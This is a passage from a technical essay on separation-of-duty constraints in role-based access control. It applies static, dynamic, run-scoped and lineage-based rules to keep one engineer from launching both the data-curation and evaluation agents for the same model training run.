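Checking whether the exclusions achieve the objective is much harder in general. Li and colleagues prove that this problem is coNP-complete, even when every exclusion covers just two roles and the objective is only that no single person has every permission on a list. The exclusions fail if a person can hold a set of roles that breaks none of them but together contains every permission on the list. Such a set is easy to confirm once someone has found it, but no known method can always find one, or rule it out, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the system.

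The search is difficult because each permission may be available through several roles, and choosing one role rules out others. People can easily get even small cases wrong. In one of Chen and Li's examples, which has four permissions and five roles, a user can hold three of the roles and have all four permissions without breaking either of the two exclusions, though an administrator might reasonably expect those exclusions to prevent this.

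This shouldn't worry a company that only wants to separate two launch permissions. It can list the roles that carry each permission, directly or by inheritance, and check every pair made up of one role from each list. If no role is on both lists and the exclusions block every such pair, they achieve the objective. Even if a company had 1,300 roles, as the European bank did, and all of them were on both lists, there would be only about 1.7 million pairs, which a computer can check quickly. The general result matters more for tasks with many permissions spread over many overlapping roles.

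Li and colleagues also show how to turn the general problem into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that existing programs can solve efficiently in most cases. Chen and Li built a tool on one of these programs. An administrator enters the objective, the permissions and the hierarchy, and the tool returns every set of exclusions that achieves the objective without being stricter than necessary.

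A company can also skip the exclusions and check the objective directly. For a two-person objective, the software makes one pass through the users, working out each person's permissions and looking for anyone who has both. It would find Ana as soon as she became a pipeline administrator. For more complicated objectives, Li and colleagues see an advantage in exclusions, because the hard check is necessary only when administrators change what the roles contain, which they do less often than they change people's roles.

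With two launch permissions, both checks take little work, and the company should probably use both. The exclusion makes the rule visible to whoever assigns roles, and the direct check finds permissions that have ended up in the wrong role. The function that lists a user's permissions is optional in the standard, so a buyer should confirm that the product has it.

### The five test cases

Suppose now that the company has made the two launch roles mutually exclusive, no other role contains either launch permission, and Ana has only the curation launcher role.

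| Case | What Ana wants to do | Should the company stop her? | Does SSD stop her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Launch both agents for T-7 in one session | Yes | Yes |
| B | Launch both for T-7 at the same time, in two sessions | Yes | Yes |
| C | Launch one for T-7 after the other has finished | Yes | Yes |
| D | Launch data curation for T-7 and evaluation for T-8 | No | Yes |
| E | Launch data curation for T-7, change jobs, then launch evaluation for T-7 | Yes | No |

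In cases A, B and C, Ana doesn't hold the "evaluation launcher" role, so it doesn't matter how many sessions she opens or how long she waits between launches. SSD handles case C without any record of what Ana did earlier.

SSD stops Ana in case D because neither the roles nor the constraint are tied to a particular training run. While she holds the curation launcher role, she can't evaluate any model, even one whose data she has never seen. This splits the engineers into two fixed groups, which may match how people already work in a large company with separate data and evaluation teams, but a small team could run out of evaluators.

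The company could create a separate pair of launch roles for every run and make the two roles in each pair mutually exclusive. Ana could then hold "curation launcher for T-7" and "evaluation launcher for T-8", so the company would allow case D and still block A, B and C. But every new run would need two roles, a constraint and new role assignments, and the constraints still wouldn't block case E.

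Case E shows why. While Ana is a curation launcher, she launches cur-1 for T-7. She then changes jobs, and the administrator removes the role. When the administrator makes her an evaluation launcher, the software checks whether anyone currently holds both roles. Ana now holds only one, so the software correctly allows the assignment, and she can launch eval-1 for T-7.

Bob gets past a static rule in the same way when he swaps the permission to order goods for the permission to authorize payments while his own order is still open. He never holds both permissions at once, so checking his permissions on any single day would not reveal the violation. An auditor would have to examine the sequence of his actions.

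The standard doesn't require any time to pass between removing one role and assigning another. If a company grants role changes within minutes, Ana could swap roles whenever she needs to, and case C would turn into case E with two extra requests. SSD is therefore much stronger where roles change rarely and someone other than Ana has to approve the change.

Li and colleagues suggest two ways to protect against a case like Bob's. One is to clear every open task that involves a permission before revoking it. This is reasonable for a purchase, which closes when the supplier has been paid. It suits a training run less well, because the company may test the model again months later for a new use. If Ana wanted to move to another team, she would have to wait until the last evaluation of T-7, or the company would have to abandon the run.

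The other is to treat the open tasks specially, for example by keeping a history of who performed each step. For Ana, that would mean checking the launch records for T-7 as well as the roles she holds today.

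## Dynamic separation: barring a person from using both launch roles at once

Static separation keeps Ana from ever holding both launch roles, so it also keeps her from evaluating T-8. Dynamic separation of duty (DSD) is more lenient and lets Ana and Ben each hold both roles, as they did at the start, but neither may have both active at the same time. The restriction takes effect when a person uses roles, not when an administrator assigns them.

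### The constraint and the two checks

A DSD constraint has the same form as an SSD constraint, a pair (rs, n) of a role set and a number. The standard's own formula goes through every subset of the roles. In *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role-Based Access Control*, Ninghui Li, Byun and Bertino give a shorter equivalent:

∀ (rs, n) ∈ DSD, ∀ s ∈ SESSIONS : |session_roles(s) ∩ rs| < n

Fewer than n roles from the set may be active in any one session. With the two launch roles and n = 2, no session may have both roles active.

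The administrator can declare this constraint without taking a role away from anyone, if no open session already violates it. The software then checks the constraint whenever someone opens a session or activates another role.

A session starts with a default set of active roles. According to ANSI's *Role Based Access Control* (2004), the software may create the session only if those roles belong to the user and satisfy every DSD constraint. If Ana's login activates all her roles, the company has to change that default, or she won't be able to log in.

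Now suppose Ana has a session open with "curation launcher" active and asks to activate "evaluation launcher" as well. The standard sets six conditions:

1. Ana is a user in the system.
2. "Evaluation launcher" is an existing role.
3. The session exists.
4. Ana holds the role.
5. The session's active roles, with the new one added, would satisfy every DSD constraint.
6. The session belongs to Ana.

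Her request fails condition 5. If she drops "curation launcher" and asks again, the request succeeds. Dropping a role requires only that the session is hers and that the role is active in it, and nobody has to approve the switch.

Ferraiolo and colleagues illustrate DSD with a cashier who is also a cashier supervisor. A supervisor may acknowledge corrections to a cashier's open cash drawer, so someone acting in both roles at once could approve their own corrections. DSD makes the cashier drop the cashier role before acting as supervisor, which forces the drawer closed. Ferraiolo and colleagues conclude that no conflict of interest arises as long as the same person can't assume both roles at once.

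The example assumes that dropping the role closes the drawer. In the standard, dropping a role only removes it from the session's active roles, so the cash register's software has to make sure the drawer closes. This gap matters much more for agents.

### One session or all of a person's sessions

The standard is ambiguous about whether Ana can leave her first session open and activate "evaluation launcher" in a second one. Whether DSD stops case B depends on this.

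Ferraiolo and colleagues describe DSD in prose as a constraint on the roles that a person can activate "within or across a user's sessions", which would cover the second session. But their formula applies to each session separately, and their description of the administrative functions refers to activation within the same session. The sentence that introduces the formula doesn't resolve this difference, because it refers to a "subject", which isn't one of the model's basic elements.

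ANSI kept both the phrase and the formula in 2004, although the rest of the text fits the narrower reading better. The command for creating a DSD constraint forbids n or more roles "simultaneously active in the same session". The formal versions of the two checks also compare the constraint with the roles of only one session, and the software never looks up the user's other sessions. A product built exactly to this specification would let Ana use her second session.

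Researchers have read the standard both ways. Li, Byun and Bertino take DSD to mean that no user may activate n or more of the roles in one session. Chadwick, Xu and colleagues, in *Multi-session Separation of Duties (MSoD) for RBAC*, take it to cover simultaneous activation in one or more sessions. The distinction is older than the standard. Ahn and Sandhu, in *The RSL99 Language for Role-Based Separation of Duty Constraints*, treat separation within a single session as a distinct form and say that constraints should consider each session as well as the set of sessions. Sandhu later co-wrote the NIST proposal, so its loose wording is a little surprising.

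On the wider reading, the software would first have to collect the active roles from all of a person's sessions:

∀ (rs, n) ∈ DSD, ∀ u ∈ USERS : |( ⋃_{s : session_users(s) = u} session_roles(s) ) ∩ rs| < n

Ana's second session now fails the check, because her active roles across sessions include both launch roles. This version is better for the launch rule because a person's permissions add up across sessions, so a limit on each session does little to limit the person. But the software has to know about all of Ana's sessions, which is easy if the company has one launch service and harder if several systems each track their own sessions. A buyer can find out which version a product implements by opening two sessions as a test user and activating a different launch role in each.

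Roles that inherit other roles can weaken both versions. Under SSD, nobody could hold a "training lead" role that inherits both launch roles, but under DSD, Carla can hold it and activate it. If the product gives her the inherited permissions without also listing the launch roles as active, it counts only one active role, and she can launch both kinds of agent.

*A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role-Based Access Control* infers that the standard's functions work this way, and suggests that activating a senior role should also activate the roles it inherits. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu reply in *RBAC Standard Rationale* that a user can activate a junior role directly. That helps someone who wants fewer permissions, but it doesn't stop Carla from activating the senior role. ANSI lets the implementer choose whether inherited roles are activated automatically. If they are, the software would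 refuse to activate "training lead", because that would make both launch roles active.

### Ana's five cases under each reading

Assume for now that Ana keeps a launch role active until the agent she started with it finishes, and that no other role contains the launch permissions.

| Case | What Ana wants to do | Should the company stop her? | DSD within each session | DSD across her sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
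| A | Launch both agents for T-7 in one session | Yes | Stops her | Stops her |
| B | Launch both for T-7 at the same time, in two sessions | Yes | Allows it | Stops her |
| C | Launch one for T-7 after the other has finished | Yes | Allows it | Allows it |
| D | Launch data curation for T-7 and evaluation for T-8 | No | Stops her only if both roles are active in one session | Stops her only if both roles are active at the same time |
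| E | Launch data curation for T-7, change jobs, then launch evaluation for T-7 | Yes | Allows it | Allows it |

Case C is the most damaging result because most projects probably run this way. DSD depends only on which roles are currently active, so if Ana's data-curation agent finishes in May, she can activate the other role in June and launch the evaluation agent for the same run.

In case E, Ana never holds both roles at once, so she can't have both active unless the product lets an old session continue after her job change. "Curation launcher" may then still be active in that session, and the check across sessions would stop her from activating the other role until she closed it.

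In the harmless case D, DSD restricts Ana less than SSD, which stops her whenever she does the work. If DSD applies to each session separately, she can avoid the restriction by opening a second session. If it applies across sessions, she has to wait until the curation agent for T-7 has finished before launching an evaluation agent for T-8. Applying DSD across sessions stops one more of the harmful cases but also interferes with more harmless work.

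### Whether DSD is separation of duty at all

Li and colleagues argue that constraints of this kind can't enforce separation of duty. Each session has only one user, so a task that needs two people takes more than one session, and a limit on what happens within each session doesn't ensure that the users are different people. Someone can open a session, activate the first role, do half of the task and end the session, then open another with the second role and finish the task. One person has then done the whole task without violating the DSD constraint. *Constraints in Role Based Access Control*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, states more bluntly that such constraints "have nothing to do with Separation of Duty".

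Li and colleagues assume the per-session reading, but their example also counts against the wider one because the first session ends before the second begins. Chadwick and colleagues adopt the wider reading and also find DSD inadequate for work that extends over several sessions. In their tax refund example, one clerk prepares a check and a different clerk must issue it. Both steps belong to the clerk role, so there is no pair of roles to exclude unless the organization artificially creates a role for each step. The company has already created two roles for launches, but a person who uses them one after the other never has both active. The software needs a record of earlier decisions to detect that the same person used both.

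According to Li and colleagues, DSD does serve least privilege, the principle that people and programs should work with no more privileges than the job requires. Ferraiolo and colleagues partly agree, describing DSD as extended support for least privilege, because permissions don't persist after the duty that required them.

Least privilege helps a launcher somewhat. If only "curation launcher" is active, a script with a wrong argument can't start an evaluation agent. Someone who takes over Ana's session gets one launch permission instead of two, although they could switch roles as easily as she can.

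Ferraiolo and colleagues also present DSD as a way to handle conflicts of interest between roles that cause no conflict when a person uses them independently but do when both are active. They accept that SSD could produce the same effect, but prefer DSD here because it gives the organization more operational flexibility. This flexibility matters a lot for a team as small as Ana and Ben. Either can curate for one run and later evaluate another, and if Ben goes on leave, nobody has to ask an administrator to change Ana's roles.

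In the 2007 exchange over the standard, Li, Byun and Bertino wanted to make RBAC sessions optional. They pointed to products that centrally manage employees' permissions for many other systems. Employees use those permissions in the other systems, so the central product has no sessions of its own. They also wanted the standard to accept products that allow only one active role per session. Such a product would stop case A without any DSD constraint, and administrators would have to create a new role before anyone could combine two sets of permissions.

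Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu defended sessions as a critical part of RBAC. Without sessions, all of a person's roles are always active, which can violate least privilege. They also thought that allowing only one active role would lead administrators to create roles with many permissions, or force people to log on and off repeatedly. It might even lead to one person having several accounts, which would cause problems for separation of duty and accountability. They are right to worry about multiple accounts for launchers. If Ana had a separate account for each launch role, the software would treat her as two users, and even a check across sessions would not detect that she was using both roles.

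But the critics' point about central products matters to a company that wants to use DSD. *RBAC Standard Rationale* describes NIST's own Role Control Center, which represents roles as groups in other systems. When a person logs in to one of those systems, the session includes every group that the Role Control Center has put them in. If the company managed its launch permissions this way, Ana would have both launch roles active from the moment she logged in. The company could apply SSD, which the Role Control Center supports, but it would need a launch service with real role activation to apply DSD.

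None of this answers the objection from Li and colleagues, who accept that limiting active roles is good for least privilege. For launchers, dynamic separation works only if the conflict ends when a person gives up the first role. The cashier's conflict does end, at least as Ferraiolo and colleagues tell the story, because the supervisor's power concerns an open drawer. But the data Ana chose is in the model permanently, so she has the same interest in a high score however long she waits before launching the evaluation agent. Li and colleagues are therefore right about the launch rule. The standard is right that letting people hold both roles makes a small team much easier to run, but for T-7 it also lets them do what the company wanted to prevent.

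### Agents that outlive the active role

So far Ana has kept each launch role active while her agent worked. Nothing in the standard makes her do this, and a launch may take only a few seconds. She can:

1. Activate "curation launcher" and launch cur-1 for T-7.
2. Drop "curation launcher" while cur-1 keeps running.
3. Activate "evaluation launcher" and launch eval-1 to test an early checkpoint of T-7.

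Both of Ana's agents are now working on T-7, and she may have done all of this in one session. The two launch roles were never active at the same time, so both versions of DSD allow it. If she drops roles promptly, DSD doesn't reliably stop even cases A and B.

A cashier can't get around the constraint this way, because the cashier role covers the work itself, and the work stops when the person leaves the role. A launch role covers only starting the agent, and an agent with its own identity doesn't depend on Ana's session. The session model described earlier is closer to the cashier's situation, because the agent works in Ana's own session and needs her active roles for each operation. If she drops the role that permits editing the data, cur-1 fails its next access check.

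The company therefore has to decide what Ana must do with cur-1 before she can activate the second role. It could require her to stop the agent, or it could let her hand it over to Ben.

Stopping an agent may not stop the work it started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists what an agent can leave behind, including subtasks on other machines, queued messages, scheduled jobs and credentials it has passed on. Suppose cur-1 has queued a job that will write new labels into T-7's data tonight. Ana cancels the agent and gets a confirmation, an administrator revokes its token, and its process exits. The job may still write the labels. The confirmation shows only that the system accepted or attempted the cancellation. Revoking the token doesn't necessarily affect work that another system has already accepted, or credentials that cur-1 obtained with the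 token earlier.

Zhu and Wang's protocol is meant to establish that nothing more can happen under one particular authorization. Applied to Ana's authorization of cur-1, it would work roughly as follows:

1. A central ledger retires the authorization. From then on, nobody can issue or extend permissions under it. The ledger also fixes a list of the systems to check and the messages still on their way between them.
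2. Each system where the agent's work could take effect, such as the data store for T-7, sets up a barrier of its own. After that point, it rejects any change that relies on the retired authorization.
3. Each system accounts for the work it still had. Every piece must have ended, have taken effect before the barrier with a receipt to prove it, or have moved to a different valid authorization. Every message must have exactly one recorded outcome.
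4. A verifier returns one of three verdicts: quiescent (nothing more can take effect under the authorization), not quiescent, or indeterminate. Missing evidence leads to "indeterminate", and a timeout never counts as success.

The barriers in step 2 are essential. In Zhu and Wang's tests, a change the agent had already scheduled still went through in the two runs that relied on cancellation alone, and in one run that retired the authorization without setting up barriers. Two runs that retired the authorization and set up barriers blocked the change, as did one run with a restart and one with a leftover process. All 17 runs ended as expected, but the suite is small and involved no outside providers, so it is weak evidence about how the protocol would work with a commercial labeling service. If such a service offers no way to inspect or block pending work, the verdict has to be "indeterminate".

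Handing cur-1 to Ben would avoid the interruption. Zhu and Wang allow work to continue under another authorization if that authorization is current, sufficient by itself and independent of the retired one. The software must repeat the authorization decision and switch everything in one step, without changing the remaining work or its permitted effects. Subtasks don't move automatically with the agent. Ben therefore needs his own authority for everything cur-1 still has to do, and the company can't just replace Ana's name with his in a database field.

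Even a perfect handover could make the evaluation of T-7 less independent. Ben would be responsible for a running data-curation agent, so a strict company would treat his curation role as active and bar him from launching evaluation agents. In a team of two, that leaves Ana to evaluate T-7, although she launched cur-1 and may have determined most of the data before the handover.

The company could still repair DSD by treating a launch role as active until the agent is quiescent or someone else has taken it over. If the company also applied the constraint across sessions, DSD would stop Ana in cases A and B even when she switches roles between launches. However, one forgotten job in a queue could then keep her from evaluating T-8, and an "indeterminate" verdict could block her indefinitely unless somebody had the authority to overrule it.

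A "quiescent" verdict also applies only to the future. Zhu and Wang don't claim to undo changes that took effect before the barriers, so the examples cur-1 already selected remain in T-7's data. Ana may launch eval-1 as soon as the verdict arrives. The software would need a record that she launched cur-1 for that run in order to refuse her.

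## Separation within one training run

Neither SSD nor DSD can restrict Ana based on what she did last month or which training run she did it for. A rule that does this needs a record of past actions. Computer scientists described such rules more than a decade before NIST proposed its standard.

### Separation for each item of work

In *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, Sandhu (1988) attached the rule to the item that people work on. Sandhu (1990) explains the mechanism with a payment example in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*. A clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk must issue the check. The same clerk may prepare some vouchers and issue the checks for others.

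On paper, the signatures are on the form, so the next person can see who has already acted. A database usually keeps a record's history elsewhere, in an audit trail. Sandhu's solution was to keep the relevant part of the history in the record. Each voucher starts with a list of the steps and the role that may perform each one. As people act, the software replaces the roles with names:

```
prepare • Tom;
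approve • Dick;
issue   • clerk;
```

At this point, any clerk except Tom may issue the check.

Nash and Poland, in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, state the rule more generally. A person may carry out a transaction on a data item if they are authorized for that type of transaction and have carried out no other on that item. In their example, clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorize payment. An officer with nothing else to do may also enter invoices, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one, but nobody verifies an invoice they entered. Nash and Poland say it would be "exceedingly unhelpful" for a supervisor to refuse all clerical work on security grounds. That is a fair complaint about SSD, which would keep Ana from testing T-8 for a similar reason.

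This older literature calls the rule "dynamic separation of duty", a name the standard later used for its limit on active roles. In the older sense, Ahn and Sandhu write, a person may carry out conflicting operations, "but only on distinct objects". Run-scoped separation is this older rule with a training run as the object. Ferraiolo and colleagues list Sandhu's 1988 paper among the roots of RBAC, but neither of the standard's two constraints uses a history of past operations.

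Sandhu contrasts vouchers, which are finished after a few steps, with accounts, which may receive hundreds of debits and credits over the years. An organization with a few dozen clerks couldn't function if every entry in an account required a different person. A training run is more like an account, because people may curate data and test repeatedly. The company therefore shouldn't require a new person for every launch. It only needs to ensure that nobody launches both data-curation agents and evaluation agents for T-7.

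Sandhu also considered what should happen when programs make the decisions. One view was that a single program could prepare, approve and issue, as long as its programmer didn't use it in production. Sandhu preferred to keep three programs and stop any one programmer from modifying all of them. This separates the people behind the programs, as a rule about launchers does.

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, by Brewer and Nash, formalizes another rule that depends on a person's past actions, this one from finance. A market analyst may start with any client. After the analyst opens one oil company's files, the software denies access to the files of competing oil companies, but a bank's files remain available. If Ana's company treats curation and evaluation as competitors within each training run, Ana may choose either side of T-7, and her choice closes the other side to her. Brewer and Nash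 define a user as a human being, not as a pairing of person and process. Otherwise, an analyst could read two competitors' files by using a different process for each, much as Ana could use two agents. The Chinese Wall protects confidential information, so reading a file is enough to trigger it. The launch rule instead concerns influence over the result, so Ana may read T-7's scores as long as she doesn't launch the agent that produces them.

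### Why standard RBAC cannot express the rule

Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr argue in *A temporal-logic extension of role-based access control covering dynamic separation of duties* that standard RBAC can't express Nash and Poland's rule if there are fewer roles than permissions. They count each operation on each object as a separate permission, so three training runs have six launch permissions in total.

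Suppose the company has only five roles for those six permissions. Ana should be free to choose either side of any run, so she must hold a role for each permission. With six permissions and five roles, at least one role has to cover two of them. There are two possibilities:

- Both permissions are for the same run. Ana can then launch both agents for that run with a single role.
- The permissions are for different runs, say curation for T-7 and evaluation for T-8. Ana is allowed to evaluate both T-7 and T-8, so she must be able to use this role for T-8 and another role to evaluate T-7. But the first role also lets her launch curation for T-7, so she can launch both agents for T-7.

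To block the combination in the second case, the company would have to forbid something harmless. This argument doesn't apply if every run has its own pair of roles, because there are then as many roles as permissions. But that is the workaround considered under static separation, and it still didn't stop Ana after a job change.

Mossakowski and colleagues trace the problem to sessions, which show what a person could do but not what the person has done. Their remedy is to add a record of the operations that people actually carry out. The launch relation already provides one. Let curated(h, r) be true if LAUNCH contains a record of human h launching a data-curation agent for run r, and define evaluated(h, r) in the same way. The rule is then:

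∀ h ∈ HUMANS, ∀ r ∈ RUNS : ¬( curated(h, r) ∧ evaluated(h, r) )

This formula only separates acceptable histories from unacceptable ones. An auditor could apply it at the end of the year and find that Ana broke the rule in June. Mossakowski and colleagues therefore also give a version in temporal logic, which can refer to the past and the future. In that version, a person who has performed one operation loses authorization for the conflicting one, so the software can refuse Ana when she tries to perform it.

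Ammann and Sandhu (1992), in *Implementing Transaction Control Expressions by Checking for Absence of Access Rights*, found that the typed access matrix, an access-control model Sandhu had recently proposed, also needed an extension to handle this kind of separation satisfactorily.

### Multi-session separation of duty

Chadwick and colleagues designed an extension to RBAC that keeps its roles and adds the memory it lacks. In one of their examples, a bank forbids anyone from being both a teller and an auditor. SSD still allows the bank to promote a teller to auditor before the annual audit, just as it allows Ana's job change in case E.

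Their constraint is called multi-session mutually exclusive roles, or MMER:

MMER({r₁, …, rₙ}, m, BC), where 1 < m ≤ n

BC is the business context, the piece of work within which the roles conflict. No user may activate m or more of the listed roles in that context, however many sessions the work takes. The constraint uses the role set and m as SSD and DSD do, and adds the context.

A context has a name made up of types and values. After a type, the sign "!" applies the rule separately to each instance, and "*" applies it across all instances together. The bank's rule is:

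MMER({Teller, Auditor}, 2, "Branch=*, Period=!")

Someone who has worked as a teller in York can't audit any branch for the same period but may for a later one. With "Branch=!, Period=!", a teller in York could audit another branch for the same period. The bank could also write "Branch=York, Period=!" to apply the rule only in York.

For the launch rule, the company would write:

MMER({curation launcher, evaluation launcher}, 2, "TrainingRun=!")

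Ana may then use only one of the two launch roles for each run. With "TrainingRun=*", her first launch would determine which kind of agent she could launch for every run, including future runs.

Crampton (2003), in *Specifying and Enforcing Constraints in Role-Based Access Control*, distinguishes two kinds of exclusion between roles that depend on a person's past roles. Under a "static historical" constraint, anyone who has ever been assigned one role can never be assigned the other. This would stop Ana in case E, but it would also bar her from evaluating any model, even if she had never used her curation role. Under a "dynamic historical" constraint, only the roles a person has activated count. Crampton expects this second kind to be more meaningful in practice, and MMER is an example of it.

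#### The history and the check

To apply the constraint, the software stores the user's ID, active roles, operation, object, context instance and time for each request it grants. It doesn't store refused requests, since they gave the person no influence. A launch record already contains nearly all of this. It lists the agent's role instead of the launch role, but each kind of agent has only one launch role, so the software can work out which one was used.

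Each request has to include the context instance, here the training run. For a launch, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The software makes the ordinary RBAC check. If Ana doesn't have the launch role she needs, it refuses her at once.
2. It looks for constraints whose context covers the run. For T-7, it finds "TrainingRun=!" and reads it as "TrainingRun=T-7".
3. It looks up the history for T-7. If there is none, it grants the request and starts one.
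4. If there is a history, it counts the roles in the constraint that Ana is using now, then adds any others that she has already used for T-7. It refuses the request if the total is m or more.
5. If it grants the request, it adds the launch to the history.

With m = 2, the software refuses a person's launch if they have already made one of the other kind. It allows repeated launches of the same kind because it counts different roles, not launches.

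If Ana has both roles active, step 3 can stop her from restarting her own data-curation agent. In Chadwick and colleagues' procedure, the software doesn't count roles when a run has no history, so it would grant her first launch for T-7 and store both roles against her name. After that, it would refuse both kinds of launch. The company can avoid this by passing on only the role that the launch requires.

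MMER also shares a weakness with SSD, since it compares role names. If Ana launches a data-curation agent as a "pipeline administrator", a role that isn't in the constraint, the launch doesn't count. Chadwick and colleagues have a second constraint for permissions, MMEP, that closes this gap:

MMEP({launch curation, launch evaluation}, 2, "TrainingRun=!")

It doesn't matter which role gave Ana the permission. The company probably needs only this version, although the one with roles is easier to read next to the role assignments.

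#### When the history begins and ends

A constraint can specify a first step, which starts the history, and a last step, which deletes it. In the bank, the history for an audit period ends when someone commits the audit. If there is no first step, the history starts with the first operation in the context. If there is no last step, the history lasts until an enclosing context ends or an administrator deletes the history.

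Both boundaries are risky for a training run. If the first step were a data-curation launch, the software might not count an evaluation agent that Ana launched earlier to design the tests. If the last step were the model's release, the software would delete the history for T-7 on release day, and Ana could evaluate the model the next morning. The software should therefore keep the history for at least as long as the model is in service. According to Chadwick and colleagues, keeping old history affects performance but not security.

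Crampton has a different concern, that histories will not scale to large applications, and proposes a blacklist instead. When Ana launches a data-curation agent for T-7, the software adds "launch evaluation for T-7" to a list of permissions that it denies her. In Crampton's example, the entry disappears after someone else carries out the second operation, because the object is then finished. This works for a check, which a clerk issues only once. For T-7, Ben's first evaluation would remove Ana's entry and let her launch the next evaluation, so the company would have to keep the entries.

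### A launch log for T-7 and T-8

Suppose the company adopts the MMER rule with no first or last step and passes on only the role that each launch requires. Ana and Ben hold both launch roles. On July 1, Ana changes jobs and gives up the "curation launcher" role.

| Line | Date | Request | Requester's earlier launches for that run | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 4 | Ana: curation for T-7 | None | Allowed |
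| 2 | May 6 | Ben: curation for T-8 | None | Allowed |
| 3 | May 11 | Ana: curation for T-7 | Curation | Allowed |
| 4 | June 15 | Ana: evaluation for T-7 | Curation | Refused |
| 5 | June 15 | Ana: evaluation for T-8 | None | Allowed |
| 6 | June 16 | Ben: evaluation for T-7 | None | Allowed |
| 7 | June 22 | Ana: curation for T-8 | Evaluation | Refused |
| 8 | June 23 | Ben: curation for T-8 | Curation | Allowed |
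| 9 | July 6 | Ana: evaluation for T-7 | Curation | Refused |

Lines 1 and 2 start the histories for the two runs. In line 3, Ana launches another data-curation agent for T-7, perhaps because the first one crashed. She has used only one of the two roles for that run, so the software allows the launch.

In line 4, which is case C, the software refuses Ana and stores nothing. Her data-curation agent has finished and she may have closed the session weeks ago, but the stored launch from May 4 still counts. In line 5, which is case D, she can evaluate T-8 on the same day and with the same role. Ben can evaluate T-7 in line 6 because his only curation launch was for T-8.

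Line 7 shows that the order of testing and choosing data makes no difference. Ana has tested T-8 and now wants to choose more data for it. The refusal makes sense because she knows which questions the model got wrong and could pick data to fix exactly those. Ben can add the data in line 8.

By line 9, Ana is only an evaluation launcher, as in case E. She passes the role check, but the software refuses her because of what she did in May.

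After line 6, Ana and Ben have opposing roles in both runs. If Ben goes on leave in July, nobody else on this two-person team can evaluate T-7.

### The five cases under each constraint

The DSD columns in this table still assume that Ana keeps a launch role active until the agent she started with it finishes.

| Case | What Ana wants to do | Should the company stop her? | SSD | DSD within each session | DSD across her sessions | Run-scoped separation |
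|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Launch both agents for T-7 in one session | Yes | Stops her | Stops her | Stops her | Stops her |
| B | Launch both for T-7 at the same time, in two sessions | Yes | Stops her | Allows it | Stops her | Stops her |
| C | Launch one for T-7 after the other has finished | Yes | Stops her | Allows it | Allows it | Stops her |
| D | Launch data curation for T-7 and evaluation for T-8 | No | Stops her | Stops her only if both roles are active in one session | Stops her only if both roles are active at the same time | Allows it |
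| E | Launch data curation for T-7, change jobs, then launch evaluation for T-7 | Yes | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it | Stops her |

Only run-scoped separation gives the right answer in all five cases. It also doesn't need the assumption about active roles, because if Ana drops "curation launcher" seconds after starting cur-1, the launch is already in the history. In case B, two requests sent at the same moment could both find an empty history, so the software has to store one launch before it checks the other.

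Under run-scoped separation, Ana can make either of a run's two launches if she has the role for it, and the software then refuses her the other. SSD instead fixes in advance which of the two she can make.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the cases are written as if everyone knows which run is T-7 and which is T-8. Unlike a purchase order, which keeps one number, a training run can be continued under a new one.

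### What counts as the same run

Suppose T-7 crashes halfway through, and the training system continues from the last checkpoint under the label T-7b. If the rule compares labels, Ana has no history for T-7b and may evaluate it. But T-7b uses the same data and code and starts from T-7's partly trained model, so it is clearly the same run and should inherit T-7's history.

If the company restarts training from the beginning, discards all of Ana's data and every checkpoint trained on it, and has Ben choose new data, Ana no longer has a stake in the result. The company could then register a new run and let her evaluate it. Restarting from a checkpoint trained on her data isn't enough. Nash and Poland describe a similar reset for invoices. They store a user ID on each invoice for every type of transaction, and if someone changes the data in a way that invalidates an earlier step, the software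 can erase the ID for that step and require it again.

Nash and Poland also let a second authorized person rerun a step without changing the data and replace the first person's ID with their own. They had in mind lunch breaks, when the only person available might already have worked on the invoice. Sandhu would go further and let a colleague take over the attribution without redoing the step. A colleague can read an invoice and take responsibility for it, but for T-7 Ben would have to review thousands of training examples. If he only put his name on them, Ana's choices would remain in the model.

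Fine-tuning is harder to classify. Suppose Ben launches an agent to choose a small set of customer-service dialogues, and the company uses them to train T-7's finished model further, as run T-9. By the company's definition, T-9 is a new run with its own data and checkpoints. Ana never launched a data-curation agent for it, so the rule lets her evaluate it. That may be acceptable if the tests only cover the new dialogues, but if they cover everything the model can do, she will mostly be testing the results of her own data selection for T-7.

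A similar problem arises when T-8 reuses the dataset that Ana's agent selected for T-7. The launch record lists only T-7, so Ana appears to have no connection with the data for T-8. She has a lot at stake if her dataset makes up half of T-8's training data, but probably very little if it makes up a thousandth.

The tests may also be older than the run. In March, Ana launches an evaluation agent that writes a test suite. T-7 doesn't exist yet, so her launch record can't name it. In May, she launches the data-curation agent for T-7, and in June, Ben launches an agent that runs her suite on the model. Neither of them has used both launch roles for T-7, but Ana's agents have produced both the data and the tests. Although the tests were written too early to be adapted to the data, Ana knows what is in them and could still adapt the data to fit.

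Ana could also escape the rule by copying T-7's last checkpoint, registering it as T-10 and asking to evaluate T-10. Chadwick and colleagues have the application supply the context instance, which they say it can easily identify. That is reasonable for a tax refund if the case already has a number when the clerk receives it, but less reasonable for a training run if an engineer can make up the name. Ana should therefore select a checkpoint, and the launch service should look up the run that produced it. The service also has to reject checkpoints of unknown origin, or she could copy one outside the company's storage and bring it back as a new model.

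### A rule based on lineage

A run's label is too narrow a scope for most of these cases. An alternative is to follow a model's lineage, meaning the datasets and earlier checkpoints that went into it. This is an inference from one of Sandhu's examples, not an established rule for training runs. In the example, a supervisor named Dick has created an account, and Sandhu says that Dick shouldn't approve checks for it. The account and the check are different objects, but the account's record includes its creator's name, so the software can connect them.

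For a checkpoint c, let curators(c) be everyone who launched a data-curation agent for any dataset in its lineage. Let evaluators(c) be everyone who launched an evaluation agent for c or for an earlier checkpoint in its lineage, or to write a test suite used on any of them. The rule is:

curators(c) ∩ evaluators(c) = ∅ for every checkpoint c

The software would refuse any launch that put one person in both sets. The company should keep the MMER rule as well, because data that Ana has selected but nobody has trained on yet isn't in any checkpoint's lineage.

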